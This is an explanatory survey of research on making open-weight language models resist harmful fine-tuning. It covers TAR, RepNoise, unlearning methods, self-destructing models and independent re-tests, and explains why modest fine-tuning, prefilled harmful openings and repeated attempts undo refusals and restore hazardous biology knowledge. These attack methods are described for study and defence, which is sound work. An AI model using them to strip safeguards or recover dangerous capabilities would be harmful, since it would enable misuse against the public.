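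An exact solution would require calculating how each small change to *θ* alters every later step of the attack, which would take far too much computation for a large model. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It finds the adjustment that would improve the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues chose a *T* that rewards entropy, which is highest when the model assigns equal probability to every possible next word. This kept the attacker's loss high for the whole simulated attack. They had first tried maximizing the loss directly, but it shot up for the first few steps of an attack and then fell back, so an attacker only had to keep going. For refusals, *T* rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

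In 2024, TAR's developers tested it on a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, using 28 fine-tuning attacks that differed in data, length and settings. Most attacks ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000, far more than the 64 steps simulated during TAR training. These were the average results for biology.

| Safeguard | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack | General knowledge before attack |
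|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 57.7% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 24.0% | 31.3% | 54.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The attacks restored most of what RMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had. Results for chemistry and computer security were similar. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that tamper resistance was a tractable problem, which many researchers had doubted. They also reported that TAR failed against two attacks that train a small set of added weights instead of changing the original ones. TAR protected refusals much less well. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, against 72.5 per cent with ordinary refusal training.

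The headline result only partly held up. After publication, the team found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained a lot of the dangerous material. A software bug had also made the test attacks present their examples in orders already used in TAR's training. Outside researchers had noticed that the results changed with the order. In the corrected version, which covers 26 attacks, the average biology score after an attack was 35.2 per cent. The resistance was consistent for about 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps it varied from run to run.

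TAR's protection also depends on which attacks its developers think to rehearse. An early version did badly against attackers who trained it on harmless data and then on harmful data, which raised its biology score to 58.7 per cent. When the team added that attack to the rehearsals, the score fell to 29.7 per cent. This shows that developers can patch a weakness if they find it before release.

TAR reduces a model's general ability. The model in the table lost about 12 percentage points on general knowledge, and the version that protects refusals scored 6.3 in conversation, down from 8.1. Developers can give up more ability for more resistance to attack. Raising *λ*₁ from 1 to 4 lowered the average biology score after an attack from 39.9 to 35.2 per cent, but general knowledge fell from 62.5 to 54.7. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured a larger loss on a harder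 test, where the published TAR model scored about 18 per cent and the original model about 45. Eight points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Users can still fine-tune a TAR model for legitimate purposes. Tamirisa and colleagues trained one on economics and raised its economics score by five points without restoring its restricted biology knowledge. But when TAR withstands an attack, the model's general knowledge also declines. Someone who unknowingly includes restricted material in their training data could therefore end up with a damaged model.

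### Models meant to self-destruct

Some developers have aimed for that damage. The idea goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, although their model did not destroy itself as later ones were meant to. They looked for starting weights that would let a model learn permitted tasks easily but make a harmful one hard to learn. They trained BERT, a small, older language model, for 50,000 steps against simulated attackers. The harmful task was to identify a person's gender from text. Even an attacker who tried 50 different settings did only about as well as one starting from random weights. The experiment showed that such weights exist, at least for one narrow task and a small model.

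Later versions let an attacker fine-tune the model to be more willing to help with harm, but are meant to make its general abilities collapse at the same time. Developers have tried three ways of linking the two effects.

- **CTRAP** simulates one step of harmful training. It then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary questions with the same meaningless word over and over.
- **SEAM**, from *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), arranges the weights so that the direction that lowers the harmful loss raises the loss on ordinary tasks. Its developers call this a gradient trap.
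- **SDD**, from *SDD* (2025), trains the model to answer harmful requests with well-written text about something else. An attacker has to make those good answers less likely, which is meant to make good answers less likely in general.

This approach avoids a difficulty that TAR faces, since the developer does not have to stop the model from learning anything. But it deters only attackers who need a capable model. Someone who wants help with a weapon presumably does, but someone who wants abusive text may not care if the model loses other abilities, such as algebra. Attackers can also check the model's abilities during training and, if they decline, stop, go back to the original download or try other settings.

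These defenses can cause problems for honest users even without an attack. An SDD model responds to harmful questions with irrelevant answers and no explanation, which could confuse a user whose innocent question it misclassified. Fine-tuning on a customer's unfiltered data might also trigger the collapse by accident. Zloczower and colleagues independently tested CTRAP and SDD, and Hossain and colleagues independently tested SDD, but neither team tested SEAM.

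### Defences since 2025

Many of the newer methods refine the same ideas. Some disturb the weights or activations during safety training, and others simulate a short attack. The table lists several that Zloczower and colleagues describe, with the year each was published and whether either of the two outside comparisons covered it.

| Defence | What the developer does before release | Outside test |
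|---|---|---|
| Booster (2025) | Simulates one harmful step and penalises the progress it makes | Both teams |
| T-Vaccine (2025) | Applies Vaccine's disturbances only to selected layers | Hossain and colleagues |
| VAA (2025) | Disturbs the weights and gives extra practice on the safety examples the model handles worst | Zloczower and colleagues |
| SAM-unlearning (2025) | Unlearns dangerous knowledge while disturbing the weights slightly | Zloczower and colleagues |
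| LoX (2025) | Exaggerates the main weight changes from safety training, with no further training | Neither |
| AntiDote (2026) | Trains against small sets of harmful added weights | Neither |

The outside teams found that fine-tuning could weaken every defence they tried, though not always to the same degree or without harming the model.

PATCHER, from June 2026, is an attempt to make the rehearsals longer. A team from Tsinghua University and other institutions describes it in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). TAR simulates a new attack for every adjustment to the weights, so long attacks quickly become unaffordable. PATCHER simulates one long attack and records the total change it makes to the weights, *δ*. The developer then uses the same *δ* for many adjustments, each of which lowers

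*α*·*L*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*)·*L*(*θ*)

where *L* is the loss on safe answers. The first term trains the model to give safe answers after the attack, and the second trains it to give them before. In the main experiments *α* was one half, so the two counted equally.

The team ran 15 attacks of 300 steps and made 1,000 adjustments after each attack, for a total of 4,500 attack steps. Running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 adjustments would have taken 4.5 million. Under the assumptions of the team's mathematical analysis, reusing *δ* causes little error as long as the developer replaces it often enough, and rehearsing attacks that are too short causes more.

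To test PATCHER, the team fine-tuned a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful examples and school mathematics. The model then gave fully harmful answers to 18.2 per cent of the requests in one standard set, compared with 56 per cent for a model with ordinary safety training. The defence was weaker when the harmful examples came from a third dataset, quite unlike the one used in the rehearsals, and the figures were 71.4 and 76.1 per cent. Longer rehearsals helped up to about 300 steps but made little difference beyond that. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

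PATCHER's developers tested it mainly on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but also tried it on models with four and eight billion. Neither outside comparison includes PATCHER, so its results come only from attacks its developers chose. TAR's first results looked at least as strong, which is a good reason to wait for outside tests before judging PATCHER.

### Computing time and lost ability

PATCHER's developers also measured how much computing several defences need.

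| Method | Training time (hours) | Total memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 | 35 |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 36 |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 71 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44 |
| PATCHER, with attack and defence in parallel | 1.55 | 91 |

These figures depend on the settings, especially the length of the rehearsed attacks, but every method took less than four times as long as ordinary safety training. The developer does this training only once, before release. Memory may be the harder limit for large models. Tamirisa and colleagues needed eight high-end processors for a model with eight billion weights, and they listed the resources needed to scale up as one of TAR's main limitations.

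Lost ability is the more serious drawback because it affects everyone who uses the model. The size of the loss varies a great deal. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, T-Vaccine and a defence called CTRL reduced Llama 3 models to between 7 and 9 per cent, roughly what guessing would give, on a test where the originals scored 38 to 46. Better settings can reduce the loss. When the same team tuned Booster for one of these models, the loss fell from 14 points to 8.

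A large loss of general ability also makes a defence harder to judge. In Zloczower and colleagues' tests, the most resistant model was Zephyr defended with VAA, which stayed almost harmless through three full passes over the attack data. But before the attack, that model scored only 42.5 per cent on their test of general ability, compared with 66.4 per cent for the undefended Zephyr. Some of its apparent resistance may have come from being worse at answering anything.

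## How well have model safeguards held up in independent tests?

Model safeguards have done much worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. Most failed within a few dozen fine-tuning steps. TAR usually lasted longer, but its models had lost so much general ability that some of their apparent resistance may have come from that damage. The testers had to develop their methods as they went, and those methods also have weaknesses.

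### Repeating the developers' own tests

Researchers at Princeton and Google published the first thorough re-test in December 2024. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested the models that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had published, using only the kinds of attack those developers had set out to resist.

Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise with the developers' code, data and settings, but shuffled the harmful examples and ran each attack five times. The original program had presented the examples in the same order every time, so a given attack always had the same result. The developers' figures were accurate and fell within the range of the new results, but in two of the three settings, the most successful run made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

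TAR had the same problem. Before any attack, the defended model did no better than guessing on WMDP's biology questions. TAR's developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised the score to about 45 per cent. Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, and the best run of each scored above 60 per cent, not far below the original model's score.

A defence against deliberate misuse should be judged by the worst of its five results, because attackers can copy the weights as often as they like, try again after a failure and keep whichever version works, while the developer needs every attempt to fail. For the same reason, Qi and colleagues objected to TAR's headline figure, an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of the 28 were variations on one approach with the same data. Only two were of the kind that TAR's own developers had found most effective, so that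 kind hardly affected the average.

The attacks also succeeded more consistently when the team used different training software or slightly different settings. Even harmless data could weaken the safeguards. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model again answered many of the harmful questions it had been refusing. The TAR model's biology score largely recovered after training on text that TAR was never meant to make it forget.

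Even without tampering, TAR's first published version gave different results depending on how it was tested. It scored 25 per cent when testers used WMDP's standard format and checked only which answer letter the model rated most likely. The score rose above 45 per cent when they asked the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full replies, so the model still had more of the knowledge than the standard test could detect.

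The corrected second version of TAR no longer had this weakness, but it often answered harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. Qi and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts a text poorly, as it does with garbled text. On 100 such questions, the average perplexity was 3.8 for the original model's answers, 5.0 for the first TAR version's and 16.4 for the second version's.

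They also tested a wider range of abilities than TAR's developers had. All the figures are percentages.

| Test | Original Llama 3 | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

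The model lost about ten points on the general-knowledge test, which TAR's developers had relied on. That test is multiple choice, so a model can do fairly well on it without being able to write a coherent answer. The model's performance nearly collapsed on the mathematics and programming tests, which require written answers. The last two rows show that restricting the model's knowledge of biology also made it more willing to help with harmful requests in general.

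Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, have since scaled back their claims. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, they said that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. In the version for a 2025 conference, they changed this to hundreds. They also assumed a weaker attacker, limited to around 500 steps, and thanked several of the researchers who ran the re-test for useful discussions.

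### Eight unlearning methods compared

Qi and colleagues studied two defences in detail. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. They used each method to train the model to forget dangerous biology, and saved eight copies during each training run. Adding the published TAR model brought the total to 65. They then tried 11 attacks on each model, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations.

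The table gives results for the best copy from each of five methods. ELM, one of the five methods, is an unlearning method also designed to keep the model's writing fluent. The first three columns of figures are scores on WMDP's biology questions.

| Method | Before attack | After the strongest prompt attack | After the strongest tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
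| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Tampering restored much or all of the lost score for every method in the table except TAR. No fine-tuning attack lasted more than 16 steps, and a single step raised the score by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Someone who tested these models only with prompts would have concluded that most of the methods worked.

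TAR withstood eight of nine fine-tuning attacks fairly well, but Che and colleagues called its robustness unremarkable because the model could barely hold a conversation. How badly TAR damages a model seems to depend on the version and the test. Qi and colleagues had given the published version 5.3 out of 10 on a similar conversation test, compared with 6.8 for the original model.

Che and colleagues trained most of the models themselves, with the same modest amount of data for each method, so some developers might have got better results from their own methods. They also used only one base model. But the differences between methods were small compared with the effect of fine-tuning. Circuit breaking did best before the attacks but lost almost all its advantage after them. In a separate test on nine models already available online, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, tampering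 defeated every safeguard.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a secret prompt attack supplied by the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning can therefore give testers a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar jailbreak might extract, even from a closed model whose weights the developer never intends to publish.

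### Counting the steps

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how long safeguards lasted, which a score after a fixed attack does not show. They fine-tuned models based on Llama 3.1 and counted the steps until the score on WMDP's biology questions passed 60 per cent. They repeated this at five settings, ranging from very small weight changes at each step to larger ones. The table shows averages over three runs.

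| Safeguard | Score before attack | Steps to pass 60%, gentlest setting | Steps to pass 60%, other four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 10–30 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 20–33 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 300 | 23–33 |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached after about 510 | 23–40 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Not reached after about 510 | 30–40 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached after about 510 | 66–126 |

Several defences look strong only at the gentlest of the five settings, where TAR's score had reached just 31 per cent when the test ended. Attackers choose their own settings, and at any of the other four they would have succeeded in a small fraction of the time. A developer who tested only the gentlest setting could honestly report resistance to 500 steps.

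The first row is the baseline, since even the model without a safeguard needed some training to pass 60 per cent. At the four faster settings, TAR took three to seven times as many steps as that model. The other safeguards in the table took at most about three times as many, and sometimes hardly more. These delays are real, but the task is very short to begin with.

The study is not wholly independent, since its first author also led the work on RepNoise and the team was proposing a new defence, SpecDef. Still, Rosati and colleagues reported poor results for RepNoise and a weakness in SpecDef. Ordinary fine-tuning attacks ruined the SpecDef models before they could relearn the biology, but the team proved that an attacker who understood the defence could undo it, though this would make the model larger.

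In March 2026 Casper and colleagues reviewed the independent tests published by then. Developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In tests by others, the most durable defence lasted several hundred training steps, and most lasted only dozens. Methods that lasted longer tended to considerably reduce the model's knowledge and fluency.

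### Combining resistance and ability

If a defence can look strong because the model is broken, a fair score has to take both into account. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, proposed one way to do this. They fine-tuned each model for 500 steps and tested it every 100. At each point *t* they multiplied the share of WMDP biology questions the model got wrong, *S*(*t*), by its average score on three tests of general ability, *C*(*t*). The final score is the average of the product over the whole attack:

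(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *S*(*t*)·*C*(*t*) d*t*

where *T* is the length of the attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps scores better than one that fails after 50, even if both end up the same. A useless model scores badly however safe it is.

TAR came last of 11 models. Its score appears as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another, but either puts it last. The TAR model got about 92 per cent of the biology questions wrong on average, whereas guessing would get 75 per cent wrong. Lack of knowledge alone cannot explain a score below chance, so many of its replies were probably unusable.

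However, the two highest-scoring models on this measure were small ones with no special defence, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The score rewards general ability throughout, so a capable model can do well without strongly resisting the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed also used only 100 questions from each test, too few for small differences to carry much weight. One defended Llama model scored 0.321 and a similar undefended one 0.316, which is effectively a tie.

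### Testing refusals on 21 models

The broadest test is TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues published in August 2026. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. Two kinds imitate a customer fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose, six are deliberately harmful fine-tuning, and one interferes with the model's activations while it runs.

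For each combination of model and attack, a program ran 40 trials to find the most damaging settings. Another model then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the tampered model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model's score on a demanding test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth.

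All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. Among undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Some models were not very safe to begin with. One from the French company Mistral scored 0.64 before tampering, so tampering accounts for only part of its final score.

The special defences made little difference. The undefended Llama 3 reached 0.88, and the same model with CRL, a variant of circuit breaking, reached 0.87. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the team's measurements before any attack had shown that it greatly reduced the model's ability.

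Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, which allowed a more direct comparison. Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune) changed the average score after harmful attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. TAR reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

In a smaller set of trials, larger models were no safer. After one type of harmful fine-tuning, the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with eight billion. If the scores mean the same thing for both models, the larger one is the greater concern because its greater abilities can be put to harmful use.

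### What the scores miss

The TamperBench experiments tested whether a model would still refuse harmful requests, so a model could score highly for harmfulness with confident, convincing answers that were factually wrong. WMDP tests knowledge, and a model that still refuses harmful requests can score highly on it. WMDP also does not test whether someone could do anything with that knowledge.

WMDP scores are also easy to misread because a quarter of the answers are right by chance. A drop from 70 to 36 per cent looks like a halving, but it removes about three-quarters of the score above guessing. A simple correction for a model that originally scored 70 per cent is

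share recovered = (score after attack − 25) / (70 − 25)

Based on figures from Che and colleagues, the strongest attack left the TAR model with 24 per cent of the original score above guessing, the RMU model with 71 per cent and the RepNoise model with 89 per cent. Subtracting the score expected from guessing does not correct for low scores caused by an awkward question format or garbled output, as happened with the two versions of TAR. Testers can detect these problems only by asking questions in several ways and reading the answers.

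Harmfulness scores have the opposite problem, because an attack can damage a model while making it look more dangerous. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, the version of one Qwen model that scored as most harmful got only 18 per cent on the general test, down from 59. It complied with harmful requests, but its answers might not have been much use. The main results exclude such cases, which makes them more convincing than a bare count of successful attacks.

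The number of training steps is also an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort, because a step can process a few examples or many and takes far more computing on a large model than on a small one. Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether finding suitable training data would hinder attackers much more than the computing does.

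Almost all of these results come from models with eight billion weights or fewer, and most concern fine-tuning. A model that resists fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to other changes to its weights or activations, and researchers have tested these defences much less against such changes.

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. For the others, the public has had to rely on outside testers, who begin after the weights are released.

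### The case for partial protection

TAR's developers have not disputed that some attacks defeat it, but they argue that it was a large advance on earlier defences. In the corrected results from Tamirisa and colleagues, the average biology score after an attack was 64.9 per cent for RMU, an earlier defence, about 30 points above TAR's. The developers think further work could fix the remaining failures, and they see a growing list of attacks as a way to measure progress. In later tests, TAR slowed attackers down more than most other defences did, which supports the claim that it was an improvement. Those tests give less support to the claim that TAR largely preserved the model's ordinary abilities.

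A second argument is that a defence can be worth having even if a determined expert can beat it. Qi and colleagues grant that some defences may raise the average cost of an attack, which could be valuable even though the worst case is no better. The value depends on how often attacks fail. An attack that works in a fraction *p* of attempts takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so one that works a fifth of the time costs five times as much as one that always works. That might discourage someone with little skill or patience, but at tens of dollars an attempt, it would not stop anyone with a serious purpose.

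Making safeguards harder to remove offers less protection when attackers can share their results, because once one person succeeds and uploads the altered model, everyone else can download it. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

The evidence for partial protection is stronger for accidents and weak attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without the customer intending it. In TamperBench, the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning was 0.26 for a Llama 3 model with CRL and 0.35 without it. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and a small share of harmful data. After they adjusted the settings of the Booster defence to counter it, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another.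 None of the defences they adjusted in this way kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

Qi and colleagues want developers to state such limits openly, as manufacturers of safes do. One standard rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would state which kinds of attack it covers and how many steps the model can withstand when the attacker chooses the settings. Based on the step counts from Rosati and colleagues, TAR would be rated at well under 100 steps, and the other defences in the table at about 20 to 30.

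## Why does modest fine-tuning undo them?

Most model safeguards leave the dangerous ability in the weights and only make it harder to reach. An attacker only has to restore access to it, which takes far less training than teaching it from scratch. This is the best-supported explanation, but there are others. Refusal training may change little beyond the first words of an answer, attackers can try as often as they like, and a defence may work only against the attacks its developers simulated. Undoing a safeguard also costs a tiny fraction of what training a model does.

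### The knowledge is still there

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what happens inside a network when fine-tuning seems to remove an ability. Fine-tuning might delete the ability, strengthen a different one, or add a small change on top that masks it. They usually found the last of these, which they called a "wrapper".

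They began with small networks whose abilities they knew exactly. One had learned to count the letter *a* in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. In some versions, the fine-tuning strings always contained one more *b* than *a*, so the network could answer correctly by counting *a* and adding one. Networks with little earlier training in counting *b* learned this shortcut. These networks then seemed unable to count *a*, but deleting between 5 and 15 of their units restored the ability.

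The team also trained small language models to write simple English stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. After one kind of fine-tuning, a model wrote twists in 12 per cent of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. The team then trained both models to write twists.

| Training steps | Model fine-tuned to avoid twists | Model that had never seen them |
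|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Counting plot twists before this training would not have distinguished the two models, yet one relearned much faster. The evidence comes from very small models, though, and a plot twist is very different from a body of technical knowledge. Fine-tuning that changed the weights more at each step also disturbed the original abilities more.

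Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran a more direct test on an ordinary language model. If an attacker trains an unlearned model on dangerous text and its score recovers, the training may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights, or it may have taught the model the subject again. To distinguish between these explanations, Deeb and Roger used facts that cannot be inferred from one another. For instance, knowing that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 does not help in guessing the year of an unrelated event.

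They split each set of facts into five groups of 157 and applied unlearning to all five. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Any improvement on the fifth group had to come mostly from knowledge that the unlearning had left behind. They measured this as

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

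For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. This rate counts answers that are right by chance. For a model that originally scored 70 per cent, an 88 per cent recovery rate would still mean regaining roughly four-fifths of the score above guessing.

Retraining can undo even forceful unlearning. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25 per cent. Retraining still recovered most of the dates it was supposed to forget.

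Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. They taught it the birth years of invented people and then tried to make it forget those years. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, close to what guessing would give. They suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge more superficially than pretraining does, which would make that knowledge easier to remove, but they tried only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, researchers who test unlearning on recently added facts will tend to overestimate how well it works.

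A low recovery rate under their method does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because if a network stored each fact in a separate place, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The method also needs facts that can be separated, so it can't test skills such as programming.

Sometimes the attacker does not need text on the forbidden subject. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data, which ideally would not happen to a model retrained without that content. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a reason, based on experiments with networks that had learned logical clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses brought it back. Almost all of the relevant weight movement retraced the path of the erasure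 in reverse, rather than being random movement that happened to make the clause readable again.

A more general theory is still missing. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that training on a related subject can make the model more likely to give answers containing the suppressed knowledge, even if the training text contains none of it. But the mathematics covers knowledge gained in fine-tuning, not in pretraining, which is where most dangerous knowledge would come from.

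### Suppression is fast and forgetting is slow

Fine-tuning can eventually destroy knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long this takes. They pretrained small models on an artificial language with a known set of rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the rules (half in the main experiment). The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their own output, but they lost the ability to interpret those rules in text only after orders of magnitude more training.

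The two processes depend differently on the learning rate, *η*, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Suppression is the result of a steady push in one direction, so after *t* steps the weights have moved a distance of about *ηt*. The slow forgetting comes from random noise in the updates. Noise partly cancels itself out, so the distance grows only as *η*√*t*. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to

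1/*η* for suppression, and 1/*η*² for forgetting.

In their experiments, Luo and colleagues found that halving the learning rate doubles the first and quadruples the second. They also found a similar gap between suppression and forgetting in a model that they pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

Safety fine-tuning is usually short, so on this account it would end long before the underlying knowledge had faded. A developer could continue until it did, but because the drift is random, this would probably also wear away other knowledge that the fine-tuning text did not exercise. Casper and colleagues suggest that running tamper-resistance methods for much longer, or during pretraining, might make them stronger. They also think there may be fundamental limits on how deeply any later training can remove what a model learned in pretraining.

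### Refusals may depend on the first few words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and choose each one based on those before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that refusal training mainly changes how a model chooses the first few tokens of its response. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

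The chat version of Llama 2 began 96 per cent of its replies to a set of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the same requests. When researchers started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2 per cent. Pretraining had evidently taught the model how refusals continue, so refusal training only had to supply the opening.

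The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by making its opening unlikely, without changing how likely the rest is once the opening is in place. In a token-by-token comparison on a set of harmful answers, the trained and base models' predictions differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less after that. When the trained models were given the start of a harmful answer, their rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than half.

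Fine-tuning attacks also change the opening tokens most. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22 per cent after two steps, 76 per cent after four and 88 per cent after six.

They then repeated this kind of attack with a training method that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. The rate of harmful answers was 4.6 per cent instead of 88.9 per cent. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, but the method cannot protect an open-weight model, because whoever downloads the weights decides how to train them. It would suit a company that fine-tunes a closed model on its customers' data.

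A developer could instead try to make refusals deeper before release. The same team trained Llama 2 on artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. This training cut the share of harmful completions from 42 to 3 per cent when the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer. Adversarial fine-tuning could still undo the model's refusals, although in several cases it was less effective than before. Shallowness therefore explains some jailbreaks better than it explains why refusals fail under fine-tuning.

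Shallow refusals seem to result naturally from the usual training methods. People who write example answers do not normally comply with half of a request and then refuse the rest. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at once almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalise what would follow. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result. If the base model's predictions for later tokens already agree well with the desired answer once the opening is in place, training has little to correct in those tokens, even over repeated steps.

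*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow. It also reported a method in which the model assesses a request before deciding how to respond, which spreads the effect of training across the whole assessment. Models also seem to register harm well past the opening of an answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the markers that normally introduce the model's turn into the middle of harmful answers. The activations at those markers clearly differed between harmful and harmless content, and the difference became clearer the further the answer had gone. The information a model would need to stop is therefore available late in an answer, even if refusal training rarely uses it.

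None of this explains why unlearning fails, because WMDP scores do not depend on how a refusal begins, and methods such as RMU and RepNoise alter a model's inner layers rather than the opening words of a response. Retained knowledge better explains why those methods fail.

### The attacker gets more attempts

A developer who publishes a model commits to one set of weights. Attackers see those weights before choosing how to attack them, and they can work on private copies, where no one tracks their failed attempts.

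In their re-test of RepNoise and TAR, Qi and colleagues distinguish two problems that this creates. One is whether an average user will remove a safeguard by accident. The other is whether any attacker at all can remove it on purpose. A defence can do well on the first and badly on the second. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

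1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A defence that stops four attacks out of five may be strong against a customer who fine-tunes a model once. Someone who tries ten times would have an 89 per cent chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts were independent. Attackers can also learn from each failure and change their approach, so this figure underestimates their chances.

The company behind a closed model could strengthen its defence between attacks, but an open-weight model's defence has to withstand whatever attackers try after its release, including training methods not yet invented.

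Repeated attempts matter most against a defence that works some of the time, as TAR does. They cannot be the main reason ordinary safeguards fail, because a single attack defeats most of them within a few dozen steps.

### Defences may fit the attacks they rehearsed

TAR and several later defences train a model against simulated attacks. As often happens in machine learning, the model may then do well against the attacks it was trained on and badly against slightly different ones.

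Qi and colleagues examined the attacks that TAR withstood. The model's loss spiked in the first few steps because the updates to its weights were extremely large. They suspect that these updates damaged the model so badly that it could not recover the forbidden knowledge. When they slightly changed the attack's settings, most of the spike disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. In those runs, TAR had apparently obstructed the first steps of training under some settings, but similar settings still let the model recover the knowledge.

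RepNoise does not simulate attacks during training, but it also resisted fine-tuning only under some conditions. Its developers had tried a few fine-tuning settings. Deeb and Roger searched a much wider range and recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as they got by fine-tuning the original.

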